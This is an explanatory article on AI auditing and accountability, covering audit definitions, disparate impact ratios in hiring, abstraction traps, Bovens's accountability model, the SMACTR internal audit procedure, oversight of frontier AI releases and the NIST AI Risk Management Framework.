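# Auditing AI systems in their social setting: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, audit proposals and the accountability gap

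## What an AI audit is, and what it means for someone to be accountable

An AI audit assesses an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and ends in a recorded finding. The criteria may come from a statute, an industry standard, a contract or a company's published principles. Regulators, consultancies, journalists, academics and companies' own staff carry out audits of software that ranks job applicants, scores defendants, recommends videos or writes text.

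People who audit AI systems have borrowed from finance, aviation, medical devices and social science. In a social science audit study, researchers might send two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord and compare how he treats them. In 2014, Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed examining algorithms in a similar way, with real or simulated users in place of the testers (Kun, 2025, *Can AI be Accountable?*).

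Definitions of an audit differ mainly over its purpose. The engineering body IEEE defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans and the like. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that the assessment must have a specific target and must aim, openly or implicitly, at accountability. An auditor meets the IEEE definition by producing a sound finding, but under the second definition somebody must also be able to use that finding to judge the people responsible.

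### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark test is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, and researchers use it mostly to compare models. The score becomes audit evidence when someone names a particular system, states the score it should reach and records whether it did. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) treats safety evaluation as one possible part of a wider audit, which may also cover the company's governance and documentation.

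Much of what is called an AI audit is closer to an evaluation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions for an audit from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a traceable process under a standard or certification scheme, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would occur. It then reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to its connections with other components, users and systems. Most of the audits had no independent external auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification. About two thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying one, so these figures describe the research literature better than commercial practice.

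An impact assessment starts from the more open question of whom a system might affect and how. Organisations usually conduct these assessments on themselves. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that they are more loosely defined than audits and leave room to reflect on trade-offs, whereas an audit compares a product's behaviour with explicit expectations. The two can overlap. In the in-house audit procedure set out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), the auditors produce a social impact assessment as one of their documents.

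Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, and an audit can supply the evidence for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of sellers who want a fair-trade label and so submit to regular audits. Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk systems need the approval of a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state designates. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how such a body examines the technical documentation and development procedures before deciding whether the system conforms.

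### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal audit, an organisation's own employees examine its AI systems. They can see training data, unfinished models and internal documents, and they can advise against a launch before anyone is harmed. But they depend on the company they examine. Raji, Xu and colleagues give the example of Google, which they say dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, a technology that later became central to its product plans.

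A contracted auditor is an outside party hired by the organisation being audited. In 2018, for example, Facebook commissioned the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its presence in Myanmar. The contract gives the auditor access, but it may also give the client control over what is made public.

Uninvited auditors have no contract. Researchers, reporters and campaign groups choose their own targets, often because the people they serve have complained. They struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues point out that the company may retaliate against these auditors once they publish.

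The vocabulary for these arrangements is a mess, and the same word can mean opposite things in two papers:

| Who carries out the audit | Birhane and colleagues | Cen and Alur | Raji, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's employees | Internal | Internal | First-party |
| An outside body that the organisation hires | Internal | External | Third-party |
| An outside body with no contract | External | Third-party | Third-party oversight, by convention not an audit |

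The least confusing usage keeps "internal" for employees and "third-party" for any body independent of the organisation, and states separately whether a contract exists.

Auditors also differ in what they examine. Some test outputs, for example by feeding CVs into a hiring tool and recording the scores. Cen and Alur favour this as a minimum because the auditor can confidently attribute the results to the software and can repeat the test when the developer changes the underlying model. They concede that it doesn't reveal the developer's intentions or whether its staff followed good practice. For that, an auditor has to examine the organisation's processes by reading documents, interviewing staff and establishing who has authority over which decision. Auditors of the drug company AstraZeneca, for example, looked at how dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the company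 itself could check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and calls examining both the technology and the processes "assurance", which accountants use to mean the degree of confidence an auditor states in a conclusion.

### A hiring tool and its recruiter

Suppose an employer buys software to screen CVs, and 100 women and 100 men apply. The software shortlists 45 of the women and 60 of the men. A common summary of the difference is the impact ratio (or disparate impact ratio), which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group.

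Impact ratio for women = (45/100) ÷ (60/100) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The usual benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.80, from guidance by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. This tool falls short at 0.75.

The benchmark is a rule of thumb, which Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* as the first step of a longer legal test. The employer may next try to show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. The person bringing the claim may then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use. An employer whose ratio is below 0.80 can therefore still have a defence, and a ratio above 0.80 does not by itself prove that a method is lawful. The ratio is also unstable when the numbers are small.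 If an employer selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is again 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

The software in the example only makes a shortlist, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. One recruiter might interview 36 of the shortlisted women and 40 of the men. Measured against all the applicants, the ratio at the interview stage is then 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.90. Another recruiter might interview 27 women and 54 men, which lowers the ratio to 0.50 even though the software produced the same shortlist.

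An AI tool is part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the software together with the people, procedures and institutions that determine its effects. Selbst and colleagues argue that in CV screening, the behaviour of hiring managers and job candidates matters as much as the software.

### The five abstraction traps

Computer scientists learn early to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest, a habit they call abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argue that the habit misleads researchers who try to build fair algorithms, because fairness is a property of systems such as employment and criminal justice, and the software is only one part of those. They name five traps:

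- The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A developer guarantees that a court's risk score keeps racial disparity within some limit, but judges follow the score only some of the time, so the guarantee no longer holds for their decisions.
- The portability trap is the reuse of a tool in a social setting it does not suit. A developer takes a notion of fairness that worked for CV screening, where a later interview can catch a wrongly promoted candidate, and applies it to bail, where a wrong "high risk" label can keep someone in jail.
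- The formalism trap is the belief that a formula captures everything that fairness means. An employer computes an impact ratio of 0.81 and concludes that it has not discriminated.
- The ripple effect trap is a failure to see how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Judges who see a numerical risk score at sentencing may come to give more weight to dangerousness and less to rehabilitation.
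- The solutionism trap is a failure to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. A court commissions a better predictor of missed hearings without asking whether defendants miss them because they are poor.

The paper addresses people who design software, but auditors can make the same mistakes. An auditor who computes 0.75 from the shortlist and stops there has left the recruiter out of the audit. The paper recommends including at least one technical and one social element, and being clear about which parts of the system are being considered. It acknowledges that including everything would lose the benefits of abstraction.

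Auditing more than the software can make it harder to hold anyone accountable. If an auditor reports only the 0.50 from the interview stage, the vendor can blame the recruiter and the employer can blame the vendor. The narrower test of the software at least establishes who is responsible for the 0.75. An auditor who wants to know what happened to applicants and who caused it needs both measurements.

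### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a scheme that organises that wider view into three layers, each adding more context. They wrote about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, but suggest that the scheme may suit other AI systems too.

The capability layer concerns the system and its technical parts. For misinformation, an evaluator asks how often the model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator asks whether people who see those statements believe them, which depends on who they are, what they are using the system for and whether the application labels synthetic content. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as a loss of trust in shared media. Those effects also depend on institutions outside the system, including fact-checkers.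 Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once.

For the hiring tool, the shortlist ratio of 0.75 belongs to the capability layer and the two recruiters' ratios to the human interaction layer. If most employers in a city bought the same software, an applicant it scored badly could be rejected by all of them. This would be a systemic effect, which testing a single employer cannot reveal.

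Evaluators have concentrated on the first layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the other two. Even familiar topics were thinly covered. Of 83 evaluations of how social groups are misrepresented, 60 dealt only with text. The imbalance has persisted. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Shalaleh Rismani and others in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Some auditors also blur the difference between model and system. In one audit that Davis and colleagues reviewed, the auditors claimed to cover systems that classify skin cancers but reported only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity.

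### Accountability as a relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This is much narrower than the word's frequent use as general praise for open and responsible conduct. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, so his forums are parliaments, courts, audit offices, professional associations and sometimes the press.

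The definition excludes some practices that people commonly call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns conduct that the actor must defend afterwards.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, debate and a judgment are enough. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, separates being held to account from merely providing information. Kun, who applies the same scheme to AI, is blunter: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens interprets consequences broadly, to include bad publicity as well as fines and dismissals, and they may come from someone other than the forum. An audit office, for example, can expose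 waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so it relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

With the hiring tool in mind, it is possible to go through the relationship and see where an audit makes a difference.

Identifying the actor is hard because several parties are involved. The vendor built the software, perhaps on top of another company's model; the employer bought it, and the recruiter made the choices. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that courts and regulators often deal with it by holding the whole organisation responsible. An audit helps identify the actor if it separates the software's effect from the recruiter's instead of measuring only the final result.

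An audit contributes most to the explaining and the questioning. It gives the forum evidence to set against the actor's own account, which the forum would otherwise have to rely on. With that evidence, the forum knows what to ask, such as why the software shortlisted fewer women and who noticed. But an auditor's report does not oblige the vendor to appear and answer questions. That duty has to come from a law, a contract, a superior within the organisation, or pressure that the vendor cannot ignore.

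At the judgment stage, an auditor can establish that the ratio of 0.75 is below 0.80. But as the legal test shows, a forum needs more than the ratio to decide whether the employer acted wrongly.

An audit does not impose consequences by itself. Kun matches the stages of an AI audit, as listed by Victor Ojewale and colleagues, to the steps of accountability, and pairs the last stages, communication and advocacy, with sanction. That pairing seems generous. Publishing a finding can hurt the people it criticizes, and Bovens gives the example of the European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose career fell apart amid the publicity over allegations of nepotism. But she was a public figure, and a firm that sells screening software to employers under a name that applicants never see probably has less to fear from a critical report.

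### Two accountability gaps

Writers on AI use "accountability gap" for two different problems. The first is a lack of knowledge. Raji, Smart and colleagues observe that developers find it hard to identify a system's harmful effects before launch, and that once it is in use, it may be difficult or impossible to trace a problem to its source. Ordinary quality checks do not help much, since a system can work reliably and still do damage, just as a power station can produce steady electricity while it pollutes. They propose that companies audit systems internally during development and keep documents that record who decided what.

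The second problem is that nobody has to act on an audit's findings. Raji, Xu and colleagues warn that a company can ignore the results or use them for its own purposes. They cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained its photographs of faces. Critics call the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound "audit washing".

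The two problems need different remedies. Better tests, more documents and wider access for auditors all reduce the first, but the employer in the example could still read that its impact ratio is 0.75, file the report and keep using the software. Raji, Xu and colleagues therefore include what must happen after an audit among the matters to settle in advance, along with the choice of target, the auditor's independence, access and professional standards. The rules might require the auditor to publish the report or the company to act on it.

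## SMACTR: an audit done inside the company before launch

SMACTR is a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it, before launch. The name stands for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

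"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" argues for internal audits because outside audits usually happen after a product has already harmed people, and outside auditors have limited access. They can feed the product inputs and record the outputs, as the Gender Shades researchers did with commercial face analysis software, but companies often guard training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Employees can examine this material and audit the product before launch. The paper calls the internal audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and argues that AI development in high-stakes fields should slow down anyway.

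### What SMACTR borrows from older industries

Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, to look for problems in a design before building it. They list the foreseeable ways it could fail, work out the consequences of each, and deal with the worst first. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply the method to ethical risks in large commercial AI systems.

SMACTR takes the design history file from the medical device industry. US law requires device makers to document each step of a design, including reviews, tests and changes, so that an auditor can later check whether they followed the proper procedure. The strictness of the controls depends on the intended use. An image-recognition algorithm would need much closer attention for finding tumours in a hospital than for finding cats.

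SMACTR's internal auditor is modeled on internal auditors in finance, who can usually see any record and question anyone in the firm. The paper cites surveys of tax compliance in several countries, which suggest that companies are more willing to accept an audit's result when the auditors follow a fixed and vetted method. That helps explain why SMACTR involves so much paperwork.

A financial auditor has accounting rules to check against, but in 2020 AI developers had no comparable standard. SMACTR auditors therefore use the company's own published principles. By then, at least 63 public and private initiatives had issued statements of AI principles, which critics called vague and non-binding. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" accepts the criticism but treats the principles as adequate until something better exists.

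### The five stages

The paper's example is Company X, an invented consultancy that builds AI systems for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Another wants software that screens families for signs of child abuse, similar to tools that researchers had already studied in real use.

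| Stage | What the auditors write | What the product and engineering teams contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the use case, social impact assessment | Statement of principles, product requirements |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved, interview findings, review of past design records | Overview of the system, knowledge of how it might fail |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents | Model cards, datasheets |
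| Testing | Test results, ethical risk chart | Access to the system |
| Reflection | Summary report | Mitigation plan, written jointly with the auditors |

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for, which principles apply and whom it might hurt. They do this partly by looking at similar products, and hardly examine the system itself. In their social impact assessment, they consider how the system could change people's health, property, rights or way of life, and how the setting could make a harm worse. An internal review board then judges the use case. It should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The worst foreseen harm from the photo booth is a disappointed or excluded customer, whereas a bad prediction by the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

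During mapping, the auditors find out who built which part and who has the power to act on their findings. They interview engineers and managers, because a choice of dataset or model that looks sensible to the team that made it can still cause trouble when combined with other teams' choices. The FMEA also begins here. If the screening tool flags too many families, it swamps the staff and may separate children from parents who could have recovered. If it flags too few, a child who needed rescue may be missed. How to balance these errors depends on values, so the interviews should establish whose values decided it. The booth has a similar but smaller problem, since some autistic people, and people from cultures with different norms about smiling, may never trigger the camera.

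An "artifact" in the third stage is a document. The auditors check that the development team has produced every document it should have, above all model cards and datasheets. A model card describes how the developers built a model, what they meant it for and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet covers where the data came from, whether they concern people and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting them. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it late, or they can write it themselves. The smile detector learned from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and CelebA's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. The detector's model card includes a warning about misuse by anyone who takes a smile as proof of good feeling. The paper includes completed documents only for the booth, which is the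 easier of its two cases.

The auditors do most of the hands-on work in the testing stage, using the FMEA to decide where to probe. They show the smile detector images designed to confuse it and find that it works less well for some underrepresented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. They run the screening tool on profiles of different kinds of people and vary details that correlate with race or poverty, to check whether it is biased. Both products also raise privacy concerns, because one handles faces and the other children's records.

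### How the auditors rank risks

The auditors then rank each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in testing, and severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. A failure that is both common and dangerous ranks high, but the paper gives no formula for mixed cases, such as a rare mistake that could kill a child.

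A conventional FMEA is more exact and includes a third factor, the difficulty of noticing the failure. The analysts score all three factors and multiply them. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* has a worked example for an AI system in a clinic, which compares an unstable model with a human error in interpreting the data:

Unstable model = 3 (occurrence) × 8 (severity) × 10 (detection) = 240

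Human error = 3 (occurrence) × 10 (severity) × 4 (detection) = 120

The unstable model scores twice as high as the human error because its mistakes are so hard to spot. Without the detection score, the model would score 24 and the human error 30, so the human error would rank higher. SMACTR's risk chart leaves detection out. This could matter a good deal for the screening tool, since a caseworker who sees one family at a time is unlikely to notice that the software overrates the danger in poor households.

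### Two clients, two endings

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles and update the risk analysis. They draw up a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks, and they write a summary report for the company. An algorithmic design history file, modelled on the one for medical devices, collects the documents from all five stages so that someone could later reconstruct the main decisions.

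The plan for the photo booth might be to retrain the detector on more varied faces and to treat a smile only as a good pose, without inferring mood. The smile trigger would be off by default, and customers would have to agree on the screen before it turned on. The booth would also tell them how the company stores their pictures. Company X could approve the product once these changes were made.

The outcome for the screening tool is less clear. The authors think Company X might suspend or cancel the project, and would need to look harder at the ethics of the use case and at whether its team could make the necessary fixes. They don't say who at Company X would decide whether to stop the project. That decision would be awkward for a consultancy because stopping would mean turning away a paying client.

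### What the procedure leaves open

SMACTR begins after someone has decided that a system needs an audit. Raji and colleagues leave that decision to each company and note that it will depend on the industry and the audit team's resources. A company could therefore follow the procedure faithfully for its photo booths without ever applying it to its screening tools.

The procedure also doesn't settle how large a disparity is tolerable. The authors expect engineers to ask how close to parity a classifier has to be, but they give no number. They hope ethical thresholds will develop, much as safety engineers have defined tolerable levels of risk. US employment law has the four-fifths rule of thumb for hiring, but Company X has no similar guide to how many more unsmiling customers its booth may ignore from one group than from another.

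The company also chooses the standard. It can adopt principles that its products already satisfy, or word its principles so loosely that almost any result complies. An auditor can point this out, but SMACTR still defines success as meeting the declared principles.

The authors concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine and that staying objective is difficult. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Verma and colleagues report that the public and other external parties do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, also worry about audit washing, and add that an internal audit may rule out remedies such as getting rid of the system. SMACTR allows that remedy in principle, since it treats cancellation as a legitimate result.

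Raji and colleagues reply that an internal audit is only one check among several. Drug makers, airlines and banks have used internal audits effectively, but regulators in those industries require other checks too. Raji and colleagues also expect the documents to help third parties, who could examine a datasheet or design history file they would otherwise never have had. This is a good argument for writing the documents only if outsiders can get them. The law requires a medical-device maker to keep its file, but no step in SMACTR requires Company X to show its file to anyone.

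### Are companies doing such audits?

SMACTR has had some influence. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions that Liu and others adapted it for medicine, so that developers and hospitals can both use it to review errors. But common audit procedures have been slow to spread. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Their own catalogue of 390 audit tools includes well over a hundred for measuring performance and only two for communicating results.

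More recent evidence suggests internal checks have become routine at more companies. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on a few committed employees or followed a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established procedures for it. Some companies now have compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Others have built general guidance into their processes, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

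The people doing this work do not seem to have gained much power. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give it lower priority than the rest of AI development. Leaders often resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Many employees have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, which leaves time only for superficial checks, and some fear that the work is becoming box-ticking. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A SMACTR audit would be open to the same abuse, because the auditors choose their own tests.

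Most of this evidence is what employees told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three reported observing people at work and two ran controlled experiments. The review also covers responsible AI work in general, so it does not show what share of companies audit their products before launch. Five of its nine authors are at Microsoft Research, although the complaints about management it reports reflect poorly on the industry.

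### Who can stop a launch

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have published policies called "safety frameworks". These deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and not with the everyday unfairness that SMACTR addresses. But the question of who checks the company's decisions applies to both. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On internal audit, seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit, but it isn't clear whether those auditors would examine the AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

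The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Far fewer had anyone whose job was to challenge the decision. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more, or less, than its framework promises, so a company that scored zero made no public commitment to an internal audit but may still have auditors.

OpenAI's internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group, has no veto. It assesses a model's capabilities and remaining risks and makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the framework allows the board to reverse them. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group. The institute could not establish which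 body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so its grades are likely to be strict, but these findings concern who holds which powers and are fairly easy to check.

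One remedy is to have the auditors report to the board. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) proposed that leading AI developers set up audit teams that follow the profession's international standards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out what this would involve in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. In most large listed companies and banks, internal audit is a permanent function that reports directly to the board and has access to whatever it needs, but SMACTR's auditors present their findings to the leadership and the product team. Auditors who answer to the board could also examine the leadership's own conduct, for instance by checking who has overridden a decision to hold back a release.

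Auditors would still face hard choices about what to examine. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they can delay a launch, and their results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. Reviews of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they cannot show whether the model is safe. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company with a yearly audit might release three between one audit and the next. Giving auditors deep technical access also creates another way for secrets to leak. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but the companies decide who does the checking. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues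 saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company.

Even a formal veto may be worthless if nobody dares to use it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call a power to stop that no one has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want companies to record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided, and to report how many decisions changed after an objection. The objector's pay and promotion should not depend on the project going ahead. With such a record, Company X's file on the screening tool would show that the auditors had advised cancelling it and would name the executive who went ahead anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the name serves no purpose unless the record can lead to a correction or a penalty. For that to happen at Company X, someone with authority over the executive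 would have to read the file.

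## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: how it works

AI developers had no shared standard in 2020, so the auditors at the invented Company X had to judge its products by the company's own principles. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of that year, the US Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company over a harmful AI system.

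NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after a public request for information, three workshops and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or industry. NIST has since begun to revise it.

### Risk, and who bears it

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. In NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the online Playbook that accompanies the framework, the typical calculation is a simple product:

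Risk ≈ impact × likelihood

Suppose an employer scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Hiring software that often ranks a good candidate slightly too low might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. A very rare failure that rejects everyone with a particular disability would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Multiplying the scores gives 5 in both cases, so someone still has to judge whether the two problems deserve the same attention. NIST also accepts cruder scales, such as red, amber and green.

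The framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes the loss of an individual's rights, safety or livelihood, discrimination against a group, and damage to society, for instance to democratic participation. Organisations can lose money or reputation. "Ecosystems" means the natural environment and interconnected systems such as global finance. A rejected applicant's loss of a job and the employer's bad publicity therefore both count, although only the publicity directly harms the employer.

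NIST acknowledges that these risks are hard to measure. Results from a laboratory may not hold in real use, and a vendor may not reveal how it tested its product. Metrics can oversimplify, and people can game them. When software replaces human work, the organisation also needs to know how well people did that work. For example, an employer that never recorded how its recruiters ranked applications can't tell whether the software is fairer than they were.

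### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing it. NIST treats this as the base for the other six.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attacks, and it can cope with unexpected events or recover from them.
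- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, including who made which decisions.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system works and what a given output means for their purpose.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with discrimination and other harmful bias. NIST adds that a system can treat groups fairly evenly and still be unfair, for example because disabled people cannot use it.

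These characteristics can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and making a model easier to interpret may expose private data. When data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect its fairness. The Playbook also mentions that some methods of reducing bias use demographic information, which can conflict with US law that restricts treating people differently because of their group. NIST says that measuring a trade-off doesn't settle how to resolve it. The choice depends on values, and an organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

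NIST's idea of accountability covers less than Bovens's. The framework calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and for everyone involved to know their role. It also calls for ways for affected people to report problems and appeal against outcomes. It describes in detail what Bovens calls the actor but leaves out most of what he calls the forum, because it names no outside body that can question the executives and judge their answers.

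### Bias in institutions, data and people

NIST describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", because their risks depend on who operates them, how, and in what setting. An earlier NIST report had worked out this view for bias. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds:

- Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, which can favour some groups without anyone intending it.
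- Statistical and computational bias arises when data do not represent the population, or when a model simplifies them badly.
- Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who commission, build and use the system.

All three can affect one hiring decision. If a company has promoted mostly men, a model trained on its records may rank women too low, and a recruiter may then trust the ranking because a computer produced it.

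Schwartz and colleagues object that organisations usually rely on technical remedies, such as more representative data, and overlook the institution and its staff. They also doubt that human oversight will solve the problem, since people are mostly unaware of their biases and learning about them isn't enough to control them.

The report also gives a legal reason to look beyond group averages. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a typical complaint is that a disability caused one person to do badly in an assessment and so lose a job opportunity. For example, software might reject an applicant because medical treatment left a two-year gap in her CV, even if disabled applicants as a group scored as well as everyone else. Comparing the groups would not reveal the problem.

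NIST gives less guidance on how to measure any of this. Schwartz and colleagues call sociotechnical approaches an emerging area that still needs measurement techniques. The framework calls for more research on whether people feel able to challenge an AI system's output, and suggests collecting data on how often they overrule it and why. An employer that follows NIST's advice will examine its recruiters as well as its software, but will have to devise some of the tests itself.

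### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The core of the framework consists of four functions. NIST divides each into categories, which state broad outcomes, and divides those into narrower subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff, plans for problems with suppliers | 6 | 19 |
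| Map | Establishes the system's purpose, its setting and whom it may affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and monitors the system in use | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The first category of Map, for example, is that the organisation understands the system's context. Its six subcategories include documenting the intended purpose (Map 1.1) and deciding how much risk to tolerate (Map 1.5). Measure has the most subcategories because NIST gives each of the seven trustworthiness characteristics its own.

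Govern applies to the other three functions because it settles who does the work and under what policies. An organisation can use the information from Map to make a first decision about whether to go ahead with the system. If it does, it should measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and record any that it can't or won't measure. It then uses the results to guide its decisions under Manage. NIST expects organisations to repeat the process as the system and its setting change. Most would start with Govern and Map, but they may take the functions in another order once they have a governance structure, and they may use only some of the categories.

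For every subcategory, the Playbook offers background, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and a reading list. The first item on the list for Map 1.1 is the paper by Selbst and colleagues on abstraction traps. NIST stresses that the Playbook is not a checklist and that organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

### A CV-ranking tool

Suppose a logistics company wants to buy software that ranks job applications, so that its recruiters need to read only those near the top. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, published under President Biden, describes a well-known case in which a hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

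The company starts with Govern 2.1, which covers roles and responsibilities. The Playbook suggests managing testing separately from development, preventing conflicts of interest, and asking who is ultimately responsible for the system's decisions. The company writes down that the head of recruitment owns the tool, that an analyst will test it, and that the chief operating officer can switch it off. It must then decide whom the analyst reports to. If the analyst reports to the head of recruitment, who has promised the board faster hiring, the analyst may find it hard to deliver bad news.

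For Map 1.1, the company records that the tool will rank applicants for jobs as warehouse supervisors. It also lists the recruiters who will use the rankings, the people they may affect and the employment laws that apply. NIST's *Map* suggests working out how a change in the system would alter the number of candidates who get an interview. It also suggests considering methods without AI, such as having two members of staff score a structured application form. The company must decide whether it needs the software, and for which jobs.

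The company also has to set its maximum tolerable risk under Map 1.5. It borrows the four-fifths benchmark from US employment guidance and writes that the impact ratio for women must be at least 0.80. The company chose this number itself because the framework doesn't provide one.

Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. The company records the analyst's name and position, and decides whether to pay for an outsider as well. Buyers can easily meet this requirement because the vendor developed the tool, so any expert on the company's staff would qualify, including one who works for the head of recruitment. Consulting applicants is also optional, since NIST recommends it "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

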